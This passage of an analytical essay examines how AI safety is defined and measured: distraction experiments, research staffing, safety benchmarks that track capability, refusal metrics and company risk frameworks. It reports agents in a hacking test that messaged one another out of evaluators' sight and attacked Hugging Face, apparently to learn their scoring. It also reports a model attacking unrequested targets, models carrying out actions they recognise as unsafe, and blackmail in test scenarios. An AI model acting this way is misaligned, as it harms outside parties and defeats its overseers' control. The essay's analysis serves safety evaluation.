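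*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

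Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines affected ratings of immediate harms less consistently.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
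|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a change. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce a few low P-values by chance. Only one of the seven estimates suggests distraction. It narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold, and the effect did not recur in the third study.

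This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, goes further and concludes from it that the argument is false. But participants rated each harm on its own scale, so they could worry about everything at once, while a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

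Some people fear the opposite, that attention to everyday harms will reduce concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about immediate harms, which could test this, but their article doesn't estimate how those headlines affected concern about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for communications and advocacy groups, compare extinction messages with messages about jobs, relationships and mental health, and argue that the latter do more to raise public concern about AI. Their comparison helps campaigners choose a message, but it doesn't show whether one message weakens the other.

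In bullying experiments by Dakin and colleagues, people who saw marginal examples took the whole category less seriously, which gives some reason to worry that the same could happen with AI safety. Someone who knows "AI safety" mainly as a chatbot's refusal to tell a rude joke might dismiss a warning about bioweapons. Researchers could test this by showing people mild examples labelled "AI safety" and then asking how much they would spend on preventing a catastrophe.

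### Who works on which risks

Attention to one harm is more likely to crowd out attention to another in staffing and budgets than in opinion surveys, because people can worry about both at once but can't spend the same working time or money on both.

Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, up from about 400 in 2022. He counted mainly organisations concerned with advanced AI, so his figures leave out most specialists in bias or privacy. They show that work on catastrophic risk grew quickly while the term "AI safety" was at its broadest, but not whether it would have grown faster under a narrower term.

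In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to bias and other problems of systems already in use declined.

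The declining share of papers on present harms may not mean that other safety work is crowding them out, because a topic's share can fall while the number of papers on it grows. Suppose a company publishes 100 safety papers in one period, 40 of them on bias, and 300 in the next, 60 of them on bias. The share falls from 40% to 20%, but the number of papers on bias rises by half. The companies had also begun selling general-purpose chatbots during these years, which created a lot of new alignment and testing work. And firms choose what to publish, so their papers are an imperfect record of what their staff do.

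Safety and ethics researchers may not compete for the same jobs. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analysed 6,442 papers from machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one community or the other. But groups with different skills can still compete for a company's budget or a minister's time. A better test would be to track a fixed budget, such as one foundation's grants, and check which areas lost funding when others gained it.

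A field can also lose skilled people without any change in its budget. Fearnley and Habli describe researchers who work on safe AI but don't want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, the movements behind much of the concern about extinction. An engineer who avoids the "AI safety" label may miss conferences and conversations where their knowledge would be useful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that a discipline's boundaries influence who works together and whom governments treat as experts. This kind of crowding out would be hard to detect in funding or publication figures.

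### Safety scores that follow capability

BP's injury rate at least measured injuries. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether many AI safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, measure safety separately from general ability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and report its higher scores as progress on safety without doing any safety work.

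The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They calculated it using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that best captures how the models differ. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. The researchers then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means "safer".

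| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
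| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability.

The top and bottom rows resemble the situation at BP. More capable models did better on moral questions and also knew more that could help someone make a weapon. A developer that reported only its ETHICS score could show steady progress while the more dangerous property got worse. A model that knows how to make a weapon won't necessarily help anyone do it, but the ETHICS score doesn't measure whether it would.

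The choice of formula can cause the same problem. A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but assigns 99% confidence to every answer is overconfident, yet its Brier score is about 0.05, because the score also improves with accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that models' Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%.

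The main bias benchmarks were among those that did not closely track capability, but tests for alignment and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more able than their supervisors) did track it. People worried about catastrophe often favour research in those two areas. Benchmarks can therefore mislead whichever harm they are designed to address, and these results don't support the idea that including social harms made "safety" too vague to measure.

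A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that understands instructions better may well cause fewer accidents, which would make it safer. Ren and colleagues mainly want researchers to work on problems that bigger models alone won't solve. That makes sense for research, but a hospital choosing a model should still care whether it gives false answers, regardless of what made it more accurate.

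Later work has tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks had results for the same 18 models and ranked them quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the skill to complete the task.

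R-Judge's headline score is flawed because a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records a model catches and the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. The program would catch every unsafe record, and since about 52.7% of the records are unsafe, 52.7% of its verdicts would be correct. Its score would be 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69.

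Wang and colleagues found no stable link between general knowledge and safety. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, the more knowledgeable of the original 21 models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added newer models, for a total of 40. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety depending on which company had made them, so capability isn't the whole explanation. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and their samples are small enough for one company's models to change some results. Two of the benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other in an early sample of seven models, but the pattern disappeared with 18 models.

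Many benchmarks also ignore the severity of harm, which engineers include in risk along with its probability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or a fail. On such a test, a model that insults one user in 100 gets the same score as one that gives one user in 100 working instructions for a nerve agent.

### Refusal rates and the agents that left their tests

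In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report in August. An independent investigation by the research organisation METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test would score them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

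Developers routinely report how often their models refuse harmful requests. The August reports do not show whether these refusal rates gave any warning of the attack, because the reports only reconstruct what the agents did during the test. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare these models' refusal rates with those of earlier models that stayed within bounds in similar tests, and even that comparison would rest on very few incidents.

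Refusal rates probably would not have helped. They measure how a model responds when a user asks for something harmful, but nobody had asked these agents to attack Hugging Face. Evaluators testing hacking skill want an agent to attack its assigned target, and an agent that refused would fail the test, so the danger lay in which target the agents chose.

Refusal rates can be misleading even for the requests they are meant to cover. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology questions and compared how often they refused with how well they chose what to refuse. It measured the latter with Youden's J, here the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of legitimate ones it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of each therefore has a J of zero. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but had a J close to zero, while Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 despite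 refusing about half as often.

A model may also refuse a request in chat but act on it when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare five models' answers in chat with their behaviour when they could use tools. Models went ahead with up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five, the internal signal associated with refusing was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring that signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe actions in most models, so something else about having tools seems to matter too.

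Tests designed for agents have a different limitation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 40 agent safety benchmarks run in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agent away from real systems. Evaluators who take the sandbox for granted are unlikely to learn whether an agent will try to leave it. In several of the benchmarks, however, agents recognise that an action is unsafe and then do it, which is a more relevant warning than a refusal rate.

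Evaluators can measure the hazard more directly, with tests that are more like a refinery's count of leaks than its injury rate. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model completed an attack on targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

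### How AI companies separate their risks

AI companies have given the most dangerous capabilities their own categories, much as carmakers have separate standards for faults and hacking. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each category has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development.

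Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, also sets thresholds for particular dangers, including one for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold, though it wrote in the system card that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about such a case.

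Each hazard in these categories has its own measure, which is one condition for successful separation, so a developer can't offset progress towards bioweapons with a better score on stereotypes. But the measures describe what a model can do, whereas carmakers also estimate how often a failure would matter. AI developers have too little experience of severe misuse to estimate how often it will happen.

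AI companies also have more control over their own rules than a carmaker or refinery does. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in April 2025. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The oil industry also wrote its own indicators, but no single refiner could change them. California's SB 53 limits AI companies' control by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, though they still choose most of its contents.

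The Hugging Face attack also fell under more than one category. The agents' skill at hacking was a cybersecurity risk, but their use of it on an outside company was a problem of control. OpenAI's 2025 framework required some safeguards against models that act against their developer's intentions, but it listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research areas and set no thresholds for them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the incident. The new rules will show whether the company makes someone responsible for the connection between categories.

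### Why two institutes lost the word "safety"

The British and American AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Both governments also removed bias or fairness from the work they wanted done. If broad definitions of safety provoke reversals, this looks like an example. The Center for AI Policy gives two explanations for the British change: some people had come to associate AI safety with emotional harm, a partisan issue in America, and governments increasingly saw AI as a source of national power.

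The second explanation fits the timing better. The American changes came after a new president took office, as the repeal of the ergonomics rule had. Britain renamed its institute three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. At that summit, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He was objecting to caution in general, so a narrower definition of safety would not have met his objection.

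Other governments kept the same broad term at that point. Canada and South Korea had opened AI safety institutes in November 2024, and India announced one in January 2025, about two weeks before the British change. If the word's breadth had been enough to discredit it, these governments would have had the same reason to avoid it.

The breadth of the institutes' work may still have influenced what the two governments cut. Bias was an easier target than bioweapons because it divided politicians, and an institute with no work on bias would have given its opponents less to attack. But the American government replaced one concern about bias with another. Neither legislature had set its institute's remit in law, so a minister could change the name and priorities with an announcement. That makes the institutes weaker evidence about overreach than the ergonomics rule, whose opponents had to win votes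 in both houses of Congress.

### Where the comparisons break down

Developers of general-purpose AI can't foresee its uses as fully as engineers can foresee those of a refinery or a car. An engineer assessing a steering fault can list the situations in which people drive, but the same language model may help one person with homework and another with a cyberattack. Developers can assess a model's capabilities without listing every use in advance, but they still have to guess how often people will use those capabilities to do harm.

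The fields in the earlier cases also agreed on their core hazard. Nobody at a nuclear plant disputed that the main goal was to prevent a meltdown. People in AI safety don't agree on their core hazard, so they can interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. The companies' shift in focus from bias to alignment looks like crowding out to someone who thinks the field began with concern about everyday failures, while someone who thinks it began with concern about extinction could call it a return to the core hazard.

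Catastrophic AI risk has no accident record from which to estimate its size. Suppose that capable agents have been in wide use for three years without a catastrophe. Even if the risk were 63% a year, the chance of three years without one would be about one in twenty, so this record rules out very little. It is also weak evidence about next year's models, which will have different abilities.

Nuclear regulators, who also had very few accidents to study, counted precursors instead. The 2026 incidents could serve the same purpose for AI, and they have already drawn attention to the security of the test itself, a cause that evaluators may have neglected. But nuclear engineers can work out which further failures would turn a stuck valve into a meltdown and estimate the probability of each, while there is no agreed sequence leading from an agent that escapes its test to a disaster that kills thousands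 of people. Investigators can therefore count such escapes, but they can't yet say how much each should raise the estimated probability of catastrophe.

AI also changes faster than standards bodies work. The car industry took seven years to produce the second edition of its functional safety standard, and the oil industry published its leak indicators three years after investigators asked for them. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, and placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical in September. Measures can become outdated just as quickly. ANLI is a test designed to be difficult for the best language models of its time. Ren and colleagues suggest that it may once have measured something distinct from general ability, but that by 2024 its results were hard to tell apart from general ability.
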